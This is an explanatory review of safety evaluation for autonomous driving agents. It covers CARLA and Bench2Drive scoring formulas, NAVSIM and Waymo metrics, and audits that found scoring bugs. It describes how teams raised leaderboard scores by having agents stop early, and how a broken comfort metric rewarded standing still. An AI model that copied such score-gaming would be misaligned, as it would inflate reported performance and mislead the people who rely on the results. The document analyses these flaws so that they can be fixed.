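# Evaluating the safety of autonomous driving agents beyond driving performance benchmarks

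## Driving agents, simulators and what a safety test has to show

In autonomous driving, software controls a road vehicle in place of a human driver. A driving agent is the complete software that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking, including any hand-written rules around its neural networks. The ego vehicle is the vehicle the agent controls during a test. Researchers compare driving agents mostly in simulation, where public leaderboards rank them by how much of a route they complete and how few rules they break. These rankings measure driving skill, but they are much weaker evidence about safety. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that good safety numbers on a benchmark do not amount to assurance of safety in operation.

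A driving agent can pass a thousand stopped buses correctly, get full marks each time, and still hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind one.

### What goes into a driving agent and what comes out

Cameras supply images. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance from their reflections, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves. A satellite receiver gives the vehicle's position, and other instruments measure its speed, acceleration and rotation. Teams on the leaderboard of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, may fit up to eight cameras, two lidars and four radars, according to its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*.

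The agent also receives a route, which is a list of points, each with a command such as "turn left at the intersection". Neighbouring points can be hundreds of metres apart, so the route specifies where the vehicle should end up, but the agent has to use its sensors to work out everything in between, such as lanes, gaps, buses and people.

A driving agent sends the vehicle steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second, but its neural network often does not produce them directly. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the open-source agents on the CARLA leaderboard and describes a common structure. The network predicts waypoints, which are positions the vehicle should reach over the next few moments. A PID controller then converts the waypoints into steering and throttle, using a standard feedback formula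 that corrects for the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. Some agents also apply rules. Two of them, NEAT and TCP, discard the waypoints if they point too far away from the next satellite-navigation target on the route, and steer towards that target instead.

So testing the network alone can understate or overstate how safe the whole driving system is. A controller or a rule may stop a bad prediction before it affects the car's motion, and a rule may also cause an error that the network would not have made.

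### Modular, end-to-end and vision-language-action designs

In a modular design, engineers build separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control. At the bus, the perception part detects a person at a certain spot, the prediction part extends that person's path into the lane, the planner selects a stop, and the controller brakes. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built a modular agent alongside their simulator, with a planner that had just five states: road-following, left turn, right turn, going straight through an intersection, and hazard stop. When a modular agent fails, engineers have a reasonable chance of finding the part responsible. The weakness of the design is that each part relies on the output of earlier ones. A detector can score well on average detection accuracy and still miss the few objects that matter for the next manoeuvre, and every later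 part then works from that incomplete output.

An end-to-end design trains the whole mapping from inputs to driving output for the final driving task. Most such agents learn by imitation, copying recorded drives by humans or an expert program; a smaller number learn by reinforcement, through trial and error against a reward. Guan and colleagues point out that "end-to-end" is now used loosely. Many of these agents keep an internal map of the scene seen from above, or lists of nearby objects, but they count as end-to-end because training shapes those parts around the final plan. Joint training makes failures harder to locate and leaves room for shortcuts. For example, an agent may rely on its own speed and the route signal and make little use of the cameras.

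Vision-language-action models are built around a language model. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is the model's input (images, lidar points, a written instruction, the vehicle's speed), F is a large model that handles both images and text, and H is a smaller component that turns F's internal result into an action a. In a single-system version, one model reasons and drives, while in a dual-system version, a slower language model guides a faster conventional planner, which can enforce physical limits.

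Driving agents built on language models are appealing because they can follow spoken or written instructions and give reasons for what they do. But Guan and colleagues caution that the reasons may not match the plan. The architecture allows an agent to output the text "pedestrian ahead, braking" together with a path that continues at full speed. Language models also take time to run, and at 50 km/h a car travels about seven metres during a half-second delay.

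### What the simulator does

Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave two reasons for building the CARLA simulator. Even one instrumented car takes more money and labour than most research groups have, and some scenes, such as a child running onto the road ahead of the car, are too dangerous to stage. A simulator also lets every agent meet the same scene under the same conditions.

CARLA runs as a server and a client. The server simulates the town, its physics and the other road users, and renders the images. The client connects the agent to the server. At each time step, the server generates sensor readings from the ego vehicle's current position, and the agent responds with a steering, throttle and brake command. The server then applies the command, advances the simulation and generates the next readings.

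The simulator runs on its own clock, separate from real time. CARLA's documentation page *Synchrony and time-step* uses a step of 0.05 seconds as an example, or twenty steps per simulated second. At 50 km/h the ego vehicle covers about 70 centimetres in one step, so an agent that recognises a pedestrian three steps late loses some two metres of braking distance. In synchronous mode the server waits for the client before it moves on, however long that takes. This keeps sensor data and physics in sync, but it also means that an agent that needs two real seconds to compute a command loses no simulated time, while on a road the car would travel nearly 28 metres during that delay.

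Designers place scenarios, which are defined traffic situations, along the test routes. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* list includes a pedestrian who emerges from behind a parked vehicle and walks into the lane, which is similar to the bus scene. ScenarioRunner, the companion tool that stages these situations, also has an easier version in which nothing blocks the view. *CARJAN* (2025) calls the usual method of writing new scenarios, scripting them in code, error-prone and cumbersome, particularly for scenes with pedestrians and vehicles close together.

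### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation is the cheaper way to test an agent and needs no simulator. Researchers play back a recording of a human drive, have the agent plan a path at each moment, and compare that path with the one the human took. A common measure is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned positions and the recorded ones. The method is fast and repeatable and uses real sensor data.

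Its flaw is that the agent's choices have no consequences. Suppose the recording shows a driver who brakes smoothly as a pedestrian comes round the bus. An agent that would have braked half a second late gets a small displacement error, but the next frame resets it to the human driver's position and speed, so it never reaches the pedestrian going too fast. An agent that would have slowed down well before the bus, which is arguably better driving, also gets an error because it departed from the recording. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the method cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or recovery.

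In closed-loop evaluation, the agent drives, so each action changes what it sees next. This matters most for agents that learn by imitation. A slight steering error leaves the vehicle a little to one side of where a human would be, so the camera view differs slightly from anything in the training data, and the next command is likely to be a little worse. *LaWanle* (2026) describes errors compounding in this way once an imitation policy leaves the states its human driver visited.

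Some tests combine recorded data with simulation. *DriveE2E* (2025) classifies evaluation methods by what controls the other road users and where the ego vehicle's view comes from. Its own benchmark generates a new view for the ego vehicle, while all other road users follow recorded paths and so cannot react to it. If the ego vehicle stops where the original driver did not, a car behind it still follows its recorded path.

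Full closed-loop simulation provides better evidence about behaviour, but its images come from a game engine, its other drivers follow scripts, and a policy can overfit to both.

Some agents in the simulator, called privileged agents, use no sensors and instead receive the simulator's exact data on roads, vehicles and people. *Learning by Cheating* (2019) used one as a teacher. It learned to drive without having to learn to see, and a sensor-based agent then learned by copying it. CARLA bans submissions that use such data because they can react to things no real vehicle could have detected. When the bus hides a pedestrian from every camera, for example, a privileged agent still has the pedestrian's position and can brake. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) adds that this makes for a poor teacher, since the student is shown braking with no visible cause. Privileged agents are still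 useful in testing, because a success shows that the scenario is solvable and a failure cannot be due to poor perception.

### Performance, robustness and safety

Performance is how well the agent drives on average over a set of routes. The stated main goal of the CARLA leaderboard is to evaluate "driving proficiency". Its main metric, the driving score, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. An agent performs well at the bus if it usually gets past without hitting anyone or blocking the road.

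Robustness is whether the agent still drives well when conditions worsen. A test can keep the bus, the pedestrian and the speed the same but put dirt on the camera lens, switch off some of the lidar's beams, or make it rain. Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues (2024), in *S-RAF*, call an agent robust if it can sustain its performance through environmental disturbances, measurement noise and drift in the data, without collisions or traffic violations. Without that last condition, an agent that hits the pedestrian in both sunshine and rain would count as robust, because its performance doesn't drop.

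Safety is how likely the agent is to cause harm in use, and how much. One can write the expected harm per kilometre as a sum over situations s:

harm per km = Σ f(s) × p(s) × h(s)

where f(s) is how often the vehicle meets situation s per kilometre, p(s) is the probability that the agent fails there, and h(s) is the harm if it does. A simulated test can estimate p(s) for the situations it contains. It does not supply f(s), because the designers decided how many pedestrians would step out from behind how many vehicles.

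Suppose an agent handles 99 of 100 test situations without a fault and fails only at the bus. Its average is excellent. But if a pedestrian steps out like this once every 5,000 km in city service, a fleet that drives a million kilometres a month will meet the situation 200 times a month. Now suppose the agent brakes every time by day and never after dark. If it is tested only by day, its performance is perfect but its robustness is terrible. Conversely, an agent that crawls past every bus at walking pace loses points for holding up traffic, but it may well hurt nobody.

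The short test distance is also a problem. The leaderboard's 20 public test routes total 205.9 km, according to CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1*. If an agent causes serious collisions at random, on average once per 10,000 km, the chance that it covers 205.9 km without one is e^(−0.0206), or about 98 per cent. For an agent a hundred times safer, the chance is 99.98 per cent, so a run without a serious collision barely distinguishes the two. Test routes have more hazards per kilometre than ordinary streets, so a simulated kilometre should count for more than a real one, but how much more again depends on f(s).

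### Distribution shift and responsible AI

Much of the trouble with p(s) comes from distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it encounters in the test. The shift can be sudden, as when an agent that has only encountered pedestrians behind parked vans encounters one behind a bus. It can also be gradual, and Omeiza and colleagues give the examples of road signs fading and of drivers in a region becoming more aggressive as traffic gets denser.

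How to interpret a good result depends on distribution shift, meaning how much the test scenarios differ from the training scenarios. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) object that CARLA benchmarks typically test agents on the same scenarios they trained on, so success may reflect memorization. An agent may have learned to brake for a particular shape in a particular kind of place without having learned to avoid obstacles in general. Only a test with an unfamiliar obstacle can distinguish the two. The problem is worst for rare events, which can cause serious harm if an agent handles them badly, because training data contain so few of them.

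Some researchers want tests to cover responsible AI as well as driving skill and collisions. Omeiza and colleagues define responsible AI as a conscious effort to design, develop and deploy AI so as to maximise its benefits and minimise its risks to people and society. For driving, this means an agent should be robust, fair, transparent and resource-efficient as well as capable. The stated aims of the CARLA RAI Challenge's *RAI Leaderboard*, a competition along these lines, are robustness, environmental sustainability and transparency. A fairness test could check whether an agent detects children as reliably as adults. These requirements only partly overlap with safety. Low energy use doesn't protect pedestrians, but an accurate record of why an agent failed to brake may help prevent later collisions.

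### The kinds of evidence

- Leaderboard scores can show which of several agents drives better on fixed routes under fixed rules.
- Audits of the leaderboards can show whether a higher score reflects better driving or a quirk of the scoring.
- Disturbances, which are deliberate changes to sensors, weather or instructions, can show how much of an agent's performance survives and which inputs it depends on.
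- Constructed rare scenarios can show whether an agent copes with a particular danger, though not how often that danger arises.
- Automated search can find failures that no designer thought of and, given a model of how often situations occur, can estimate their probability.
- Tests of fairness, explanation and energy use can show whether risk falls evenly on different people, whether an agent's stated reasons match its actions, and what it costs to run.
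- Records of deployed vehicles can show how often harm has actually occurred, for the roads and software versions they cover.
- Comparisons between simulated and real driving can show how far a result from the simulator holds on the road.

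## How simulation leaderboards score driving

Other benchmarks have taken over the driving score of the CARLA Leaderboard, so its quirks affect many published results on simulated driving.

### Routes, scenarios and the end of a run

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) reports that the CARLA leaderboard's 90 public training routes average 8.67 km and that its 20 validation routes are longer. Each route contains around 100 scenarios, of 38 types. In one type, roadworks force the car into the oncoming lane. In another, an emergency vehicle approaches from behind on a multi-lane road. The routes cover freeways, cities, residential districts and countryside, with varying weather and times of day. For the official ranking, agents drive secret routes in a different town.

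Teams enter one of two tracks. Agents on the SENSORS track have only their sensors and a list of route points, while agents on the MAP track also get a high-definition map of the roads.

Five events end a run before the destination:

- The agent strays more than 30 metres from the route.
- It takes no action for 180 simulated seconds.
- The simulator and the agent lose contact for 60 seconds.
- The route takes too long to finish.
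- The agent's own code fails.

When a route ends early, the agent keeps the score it has reached, and the evaluation continues with the next route. A collision does not end the route, so an agent that hits a pedestrian behind a bus drives on and earns points for the rest of it.

### The driving score in versions 2.0 and 2.1

The driving score for route i is R_i × P_i, where R_i is route completion in per cent and P_i is the infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The overall driving score is the mean of these route scores, which can differ from the product of mean completion and mean penalty. Suppose an agent finishes one route with a penalty of 0.5 and drives half of another without an infraction. It scores 50 on each, so its overall score is 50, but multiplying the two averages (75 per cent and 0.75) would give about 56.

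The two current versions of the leaderboard differ in how they compute P. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies the penalty by a factor p that depends on its type:

P = Π p_j^(n_j)

where n_j is the number of infractions of type j. Version 2.1 adds up the infractions instead, each with a coefficient c, and divides:

P = 1 / (1 + Σ c_j n_j)

| Infraction | p in 2.0 | c in 2.1 | P after one, 2.0 / 2.1 | P after ten, 2.0 / 2.1 |
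|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.001 / 0.09 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.006 / 0.13 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.013 / 0.14 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.028 / 0.20 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.028 / 0.20 |
| Exceeding a scenario's four-minute limit | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.028 / 0.20 |
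| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.107 / 0.29 |

A single infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount in both versions. The scores diverge when infractions accumulate, as they do on a 10 km route with 100 scenarios.

Two further rules have no fixed coefficient. At every quarter of the route, the leaderboard compares the agent's speed with that of nearby traffic, and the penalty for driving too slowly can be as large as the one for running a red light. Speeding has no equivalent penalty. The leaderboard also uses the penalty to cancel any credit for distance driven off the road.

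Under version 2.1, all of these drives score exactly 50:

- half the route, without a fault
- the whole route, with one pedestrian hit
- the whole route, with four stop signs run
- the whole route, with one red light run and one collision with a lamp post.

Those trade-offs may be acceptable for comparing how far and how lawfully agents drive, but they make no sense as a measure of harm, because the first drive hurts nobody and the second may kill someone. The formula also leaves out impact speed, so grazing a pedestrian at walking pace incurs the same penalty as running one down at 50 km/h.

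A collision also deducts fewer points when the agent has already committed other infractions. An agent that completes the route with no other infractions loses 50 points for hitting a pedestrian. If it has already run ten red lights, the same collision lowers its score from 20 to 16.7 under version 2.1, and from 2.8 to 1.4 under version 2.0.

### Why stopping early paid

Multiplied penalties had a side effect that distorted the rankings for a while. Take an agent that commits L infractions per full route, evenly spread, each of which multiplies its penalty by p. After a share r of the route, its score under version 2.0 is

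S(r) = 100 r p^(Lr)

The first part, 100r, grows steadily with distance. The second part shrinks exponentially. To find where the product peaks, take the logarithm, ln S = ln 100 + ln r + Lr ln p, and set its derivative 1/r + L ln p to zero. The result is

r = 1 / (L ln(1/p))

For an agent that hits ten vehicles per route (L = 10, p = 0.6), the score peaks at r = 0.196, about a fifth of the way along the route. If the agent stops there, it scores 7.2, compared with 0.6 if it finishes the route.

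Under version 2.1, the same agent scores 100r / (1 + 0.7 × 10r). The derivative, 100 / (1 + 7r)², is always positive, so the score rises with every further metre driven.

| Share of route driven | Score under 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 19.6% | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Only fairly good agents scored highest by finishing the route. The score peaks before the end of the route whenever L ln(1/p) is greater than 1, that is, when the agent would finish with a penalty below 1/e (about 0.37). Two vehicle collisions in 10 km are enough to bring the penalty below that threshold.

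Zimmerlin and colleagues published this analysis in December 2024, after using the trick themselves. They estimated that the route length was 10.295 km and that each kilometre multiplied their agent's penalty by 0.43, which puts the best stopping point at 1.18 km. In practice, they had the agent measure its distance with the speed sensor and set its target speed to zero after 1.5 km. A stationary agent soon triggers the rule about taking no action, which ends the run.

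On the public validation routes, the agent completed 68.5 per cent of the distance and scored 0.96 when left to drive. When it stopped early, it completed only 11.5 per cent but scored 5.10. The network was the same in both cases, so the fivefold gain did not come from better driving.

With early stopping, the agent came first on the MAP track and second on the SENSORS track of the 2024 CARLA Challenge. In Zimmerlin and colleagues' comparison on the secret routes, the best score was 6.9 out of 100, and no agent completed more than 18.1 per cent of the distance. They infer that every good submission stopped early, either on purpose or in effect. This is likely, though low completion could also mean that an agent got stuck. They also found that the same agent's score could vary by more than one point between submissions, a large difference when all the scores lie between 1 and 7.

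In March 2025, CARLA released version 2.1, which kept the routes and scenarios but replaced the penalty formula. CARLA wrote that participants had learned to get high scores by ending the simulation at the right moment, which went against the spirit of the competition. It advises against comparing version 2.1 scores with those from the previous version, because the new formula raises scores overall. The new penalty falls steeply at first and then flattens out. CARLA calls it "linear", but only the sum in its denominator grows linearly.

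Because of that flattening, finishing the route may add little to the score. In the example above, the second half is worth 1.4 points. The proof that driving on always raises the score assumes that infractions are spread evenly along the route. Suppose an agent has driven half the route without an infraction and can expect to hit a pedestrian and a car in the second half. It scores 50 points if it stops and 100 / 2.7, or 37, if it finishes. A team that knew where the hard scenarios were could still raise its score by having the agent stop before them.

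Zimmerlin and colleagues had instead proposed basing the penalty on infractions per kilometre. An agent with a constant infraction rate would then have a constant penalty, and its score would rise linearly with distance, which gives a much stronger incentive to finish. With the original factors, however, hitting one pedestrian in 10.3 km would leave a score of about 93, compared with 50 under the organisers' formula, so Zimmerlin and colleagues suggested lowering the factors.

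### Bench2Drive and its short routes

Another way to limit runaway penalties is to use short routes. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, each about 150 metres long with a single scenario. The routes cover 44 scenario types, with five routes for each type in different towns and weather.

One argument for short routes is that scores on long routes vary too much between runs. If three runs each complete 90 per cent of a long route but pass zero, one and two red lights, and each violation multiplies the score by 0.7, the scores are 90, 63 and 44.1. Luck at two junctions can therefore roughly halve the score, which makes it hard to tell which of two agents is better. Short routes leave less room for penalties to accumulate, and a failure also shows which situation the agent could not handle.

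Bench2Drive reports four numbers:

Bench2Drive calculates driving score with the CARLA 2.0 formula, which multiplies penalties, and averages the results over its 220 routes. It did not adopt the CARLA Leaderboard's 2025 change, so Bench2Drive and CARLA 2.1 calculate driving score differently.

**Success rate** is the percentage of routes that the agent finishes within the time limit and without an infraction. Jia and colleagues also break it down by five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

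**Efficiency** is the agent's speed as a percentage of the average speed of nearby vehicles, measured 20 times per route. Unlike CARLA, Bench2Drive leaves this check out of the driving score. An agent that drives faster than the traffic gets more than 100 per cent, so a high percentage is weak evidence of good driving. In the first round of results, VAD had the highest efficiency, at 158 per cent, but succeeded on only 15 per cent of routes.

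**Comfort** is the share of 20-time-step segments in which acceleration, turning rate and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits derived from human driving. The limit for braking is 4.05 m/s². An emergency stop for a pedestrian would normally exceed that and lower the comfort score, even though stopping is the right response. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports implementation errors in this metric and shows that it rewards standing still.

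Jia and colleagues also supplied a common training set, recorded by a privileged agent called Think2Drive. Teams had previously collected their own data, so a better score could come from better data as easily as from a better design.

In the first results, AD-MLP, a small network that receives only the vehicle's own past motion and no camera or lidar data, got a driving score of 18.05 without succeeding on a single route. DriveAdapter, the best of these first agents, scored 64.22 with a success rate of 33 per cent.

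The same experiment illustrates the weakness of open-loop evaluation. UniAD, an end-to-end agent, planned paths that were on average 0.73 metres from the recorded ones, while TCP-traj, a version of the agent TCP, was off by 1.70 metres. But when the two actually drove, TCP-traj scored higher, with 59.90 to UniAD's 45.81. A large open-loop error can still reveal a broken model, as AD-MLP's error of 3.64 metres did.

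### nuPlan and NAVSIM

Unlike CARLA, nuPlan and NAVSIM start from recordings of real traffic, and each gives something up in exchange.

nuPlan offers closed-loop tests of planning. The planner produces a new path again and again while a short scene unfolds. Like a privileged agent, though, it receives the positions of roads and road users as data and never sees an image, so a good nuPlan score is evidence about decisions made with perfect perception.

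NAVSIM uses real camera images and lidar points, but it allows the agent only one decision. According to Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, the agent receives the current sensor data and three earlier frames, half a second apart, and chooses a path. Software then drives a simple model of the car along that path for four seconds. The agent cannot correct the path during that time, and all other road users move as they did in the recording, regardless of what the car does.

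NAVSIM's Predictive Driver Model Score combines five sub-scores and closely resembles nuPlan's own closed-loop score. With the weights that Dauner and colleagues give, it is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

The symbols have the following meanings:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 without such a collision, 0.5 after one with a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 after one with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist.
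- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and otherwise 1.
- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision, assuming that it keeps its speed and heading, and otherwise 0.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance gained along the route as a fraction of what a strong reference planner could safely have gained.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within human limits, and otherwise 0.

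If either of the first two factors is zero, the score for the scene is zero. An agent that hits a pedestrian therefore gets 0, whereas CARLA would halve its score. TTC also penalises near misses, which CARLA ignores. But a stationary car that plans to stay put gets full marks for everything except progress and scores 7/12, or 58 per cent, even if the road ahead is clear.

"At fault" needs a definition because the recorded traffic cannot react to avoid the ego vehicle. NAVSIM counts collisions with stationary objects, collisions at the front of the ego vehicle, and side collisions when the ego vehicle is in a junction or across several lanes. If the ego vehicle brakes for a pedestrian and the recorded vehicle behind drives into it, NAVSIM does not penalize the agent. This is fair to the agent, but needless hard braking in dense traffic then has milder consequences in the score than it would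 on a road.

This first version does not score whether the agent obeys traffic lights. Dauner and colleagues tried to include this but found that the labels in the data often wrongly showed the human driver running a red light.

They also had to remove easy scenes. A rule that keeps the car going straight at constant speed scored 78.7 on the unfiltered data, because most recorded driving is uneventful. They dropped the scenes this rule handled well, along with scenes where the human driver scored badly, usually because of labelling errors. The rule then scored 22.4 and human drivers scored 94.9. The filtered test measures skill better, but its scenes are less representative of ordinary driving, so the average score doesn't estimate how an agent would do on a normal trip.

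NAVSIM's second version replaces this score with an extended one, EPDMS. Like the original, it combines hard safety constraints with softer goals for driving quality, as described in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026). That paper calls the method pseudo-simulation, since it still builds on real recordings. The score runs from 0 to 1, and papers usually multiply it by 100, as *Expand-and-Prune* (2026) does. A NAVSIM result of 90 is barely comparable to a CARLA driving score of 90, even though the numbers look the same.

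### Waymo's rater-based score

The driverless taxi company Waymo has released WOD-E2E, a dataset of recorded drives for end-to-end agents. Guan and colleagues group it with tests of rare situations and with tests that take human preferences into account. People rate possible ways of driving through a scene, and an agent's plan scores well if it agrees with the raters' preferences.

Having raters judge plans addresses one complaint about open-loop evaluation, because raters can prefer a plan that is more cautious than the recorded drive. However, they are still judging a plan, so the test does not show what would have happened next. Two plans can look equally sensible to a rater even when only one leaves enough room to brake.

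### Leading scores and the state of the CARLA challenge

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published Bench2Drive scores as of November 2026. Its system adds other software around a trained driving model. A small vision-language model analyzes the scene and proposes tasks, such as passing an obstacle, which purpose-built skills then carry out. The skills sometimes set the speed while the driving model steers, and a safety filter checks the final command. The best results used AutoMoT, a vision-language-action model. Bench2Drive now has two versions, 0.0.3 and 0.0.4, each with its own set of 220 routes covering the same 44 scenario types.

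| Agent | Driving score / success rate, v0.0.3 | Driving score / success rate, v0.0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT with ROSE-Drive | 97.71 / 92.73% | 97.66 / 93.18% |
| AutoMoT alone | 89.68 / 75.45% | 84.32 / 66.36% |
| PDM-Lite (privileged) | 97.02 / 92.27% | – |
| LEAD expert (privileged) | – | 95.59 / 87.28% |

The system beats a privileged agent on both route sets. TFv6, an end-to-end agent without such a layer, had already scored 95. Public rankings lag behind these results. AlignDrive leads Bench2Drive's undated online list with 89.07, and the list includes neither TFv6 nor ROSE-Drive.

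The record warrants some caution because the headline scores include routes used to develop the system. Between versions, coding agents used some of the benchmark's own routes to analyse the system's failures and rewrite its skills. Huang and colleagues checked for overfitting by freezing the system after work on v0.0.3 and running it on v0.0.4. It scored 95.1, so most of the gain carried over to new places. On v0.0.3 routes kept out of development, the final system scored 97.91, but AutoMoT alone already scored 97.63. Those routes were evidently easy, so they are a weak test of what the extra layer adds. On the held-out v0.0.4 routes, the gain was larger, from 87.16 to 98.43.

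Huang and colleagues never used Longest6, a CARLA benchmark of 36 longer routes, for development. AutoMoT's driving score on it rose from 25 to 52 with the added layer, and route completion rose from 70 to 91 per cent. The system still lost almost half its points to infractions.

None of these scores account for computing time, because CARLA pauses the simulation while the agent computes. Huang and colleagues replayed recorded inputs on a fast graphics card and measured a median of 107 milliseconds per step for ROSE-Drive with AutoMoT, with one step in ten taking 340 milliseconds or more. Both figures exceed the 50 milliseconds that each step simulates.

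Even a score this close to 100 can hide a consistent failure. An agent could drive 215 of the 220 routes perfectly and hit a pedestrian in all five routes of a single scenario type, finishing each one. It would lose 50 points on each of those five routes, leaving it with a driving score of 98.9, which is higher than the record, and a success rate of 97.7 per cent. Only the results for each scenario type would show that the agent never stopped for that pedestrian.

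The CARLA Autonomous Driving Challenge ran every year from 2019 to 2024, and its format called for 10 routes in two kinds of weather, with five repetitions. It did not run in 2025, which CARLA attributed to unforeseen circumstances, and the challenge page has no entry for 2026. The organisers encourage teams to keep running the leaderboard on their own machines. Results that teams produce this way on public routes lack the protection of being tested on secret routes, which the competition provided.

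### What each score counts

| Score | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA 2.1 driving score | Distance covered; collisions by type; red lights, stop signs and emergency vehicles; blocked scenarios; driving too slowly or off the road | Impact speed and injury; near misses; speeding; comfort; computing time |
| Bench2Drive driving score | Distance covered and infractions on short routes, with multiplied penalties | Impact speed and injury; near misses; speed relative to traffic; computing time |
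| Bench2Drive success rate | Routes finished in time without an infraction | Severity: a missed stop sign and a pedestrian hit count the same |
| Bench2Drive efficiency and comfort | Speed relative to nearby traffic; smoothness of motion | Collisions and traffic violations |
| nuPlan closed-loop score | Planning over a short scene, with sub-scores much like NAVSIM's | Perception from cameras and lidar |
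| NAVSIM PDMS (first version) | At-fault collisions; leaving the drivable area; near misses; progress; comfort, all over four seconds | Traffic lights; correcting an earlier mistake; reactions of other road users |
| Waymo's rater-based score | Agreement of a plan with human preferences in recorded scenes | What would happen if the car followed the plan |

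## What audits of the leaderboards found

In October 2026, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, a group at BMW and two universities, published an audit of Bench2Drive showing that its software applied the scoring rules incorrectly in several places. They reran eight agents on all 220 routes and saved the car's motion at every time step, which published results leave out.

### How a comfort score came to measure standing still

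Bench2Drive took its comfort limits from nuPlan, whose developers had derived them from human driving recorded ten times a second, with angles in radians. CARLA records twenty times a second and gives turning rates in degrees. The adaptation went wrong at several steps:

- To get jerk, the code divides a change in acceleration by the time between two readings. It assumes 0.1 seconds where CARLA uses 0.05, so every jerk value is off by a factor of two. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues write that this inflates the jerk. Dividing by too long a time should by itself make it too small, so the direction of this particular error is doubtful.
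- nuPlan smooths acceleration over 0.8 seconds and jerk over 1.5 seconds to remove noise. Bench2Drive uses seven readings, or 0.35 seconds, and much of the noise then counts as jerk.
- The code compares degrees with limits in radians, an error of a factor of 57. A car taking a bend at 10 degrees per second turns at 0.17 radians per second, but the code checks the number 10 against the limit.
- For turning acceleration, the code smooths the turning rate but never works out how fast it changes. It then checks the rate against a limit for acceleration.
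- The code smooths each one-second segment separately, which distorts the values at both ends of every segment.

The score is the share of segments passed. A moving car fails almost every segment and a stationary car passes them all, so standing still raises the score. For example, an agent that finishes a route in 30 seconds and fails every segment would score 0. An agent that gets stuck after 10 seconds and stands still for 50 more would pass 50 of its 60 one-second segments and score 83.

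| Agent | Time standing still | Original comfort | Corrected comfort | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6% | 46.0 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 45.7% | 39.3 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 32.2% | 31.7 | 25.9 | 87.7 |
| CaRL (privileged) | 24.8% | 22.8 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Orion | 23.1% | 14.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| PDM-Lite (privileged) | 20.4% | 22.8 | 35.8 | 96.6 |
| TFv6 | 19.8% | 19.6 | 29.2 | 94.5 |
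| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1% | 7.8 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

For most of the eight agents, the original comfort score is within three points of the percentage of time the agent spends standing still. The two are correlated at r = 0.97, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

Fixing the arithmetic alone lowers r only to 0.66, because a stationary car still passes every segment. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues therefore also divided each route into 100 equal stretches of one or two metres and scored those instead of seconds. A car then gains nothing by standing still, and r falls to 0.06. Orion moves from seventh place to first, and VAD from first to fifth.

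The new score was designed to remove the link with standing still, so its low correlation with standing still only confirms that the design works. Speed provides an independent check, assuming that faster driving should be less comfortable. The new score falls as speed relative to traffic rises (r = −0.69), but with eight agents this correlation narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

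Under the original comfort score, agents with higher driving scores tended to rate as less comfortable (r = −0.73), which suggested that hard scenarios required harsh driving. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found no sign of that trade-off after correcting the score and comparing agents at equal speed, though eight agents are too few to rule out a weak one.

### A controller that steered for the agent

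The audit's other findings concern the driving score. Bench2Drive's default controller turns an agent's waypoints into steering. It computes one steering angle towards a spot about four metres ahead on the agent's path and another towards the next route point. It uses the second angle whenever that angle is smaller or the tracking error is large. This rule should steady the car on straight roads, but in some scenarios it replaced the agent's steering in more than half of all time steps.

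Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched the rule off and reran the two agents in their set that use this controller, on a ten-route subset called Dev10. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and the number of routes it finished without an infraction fell from three to zero. VAD's score hardly changed, going from 52.37 to 52.49. They also tested a car with no sensors, which drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers toward the next route point. Under the default rules, this car finished two routes without an infraction and scored 48.57, less than five points below UniAD and VAD, two of the field's best-known agents.

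The rule can also do harm when the car has to swerve around an obstacle, because the controller may replace the sharp steering angle needed with the shallower one towards the route point. Guan and colleagues list the general risk that the choice of controller hides weaknesses in the network, and recommend that researchers report controller details.

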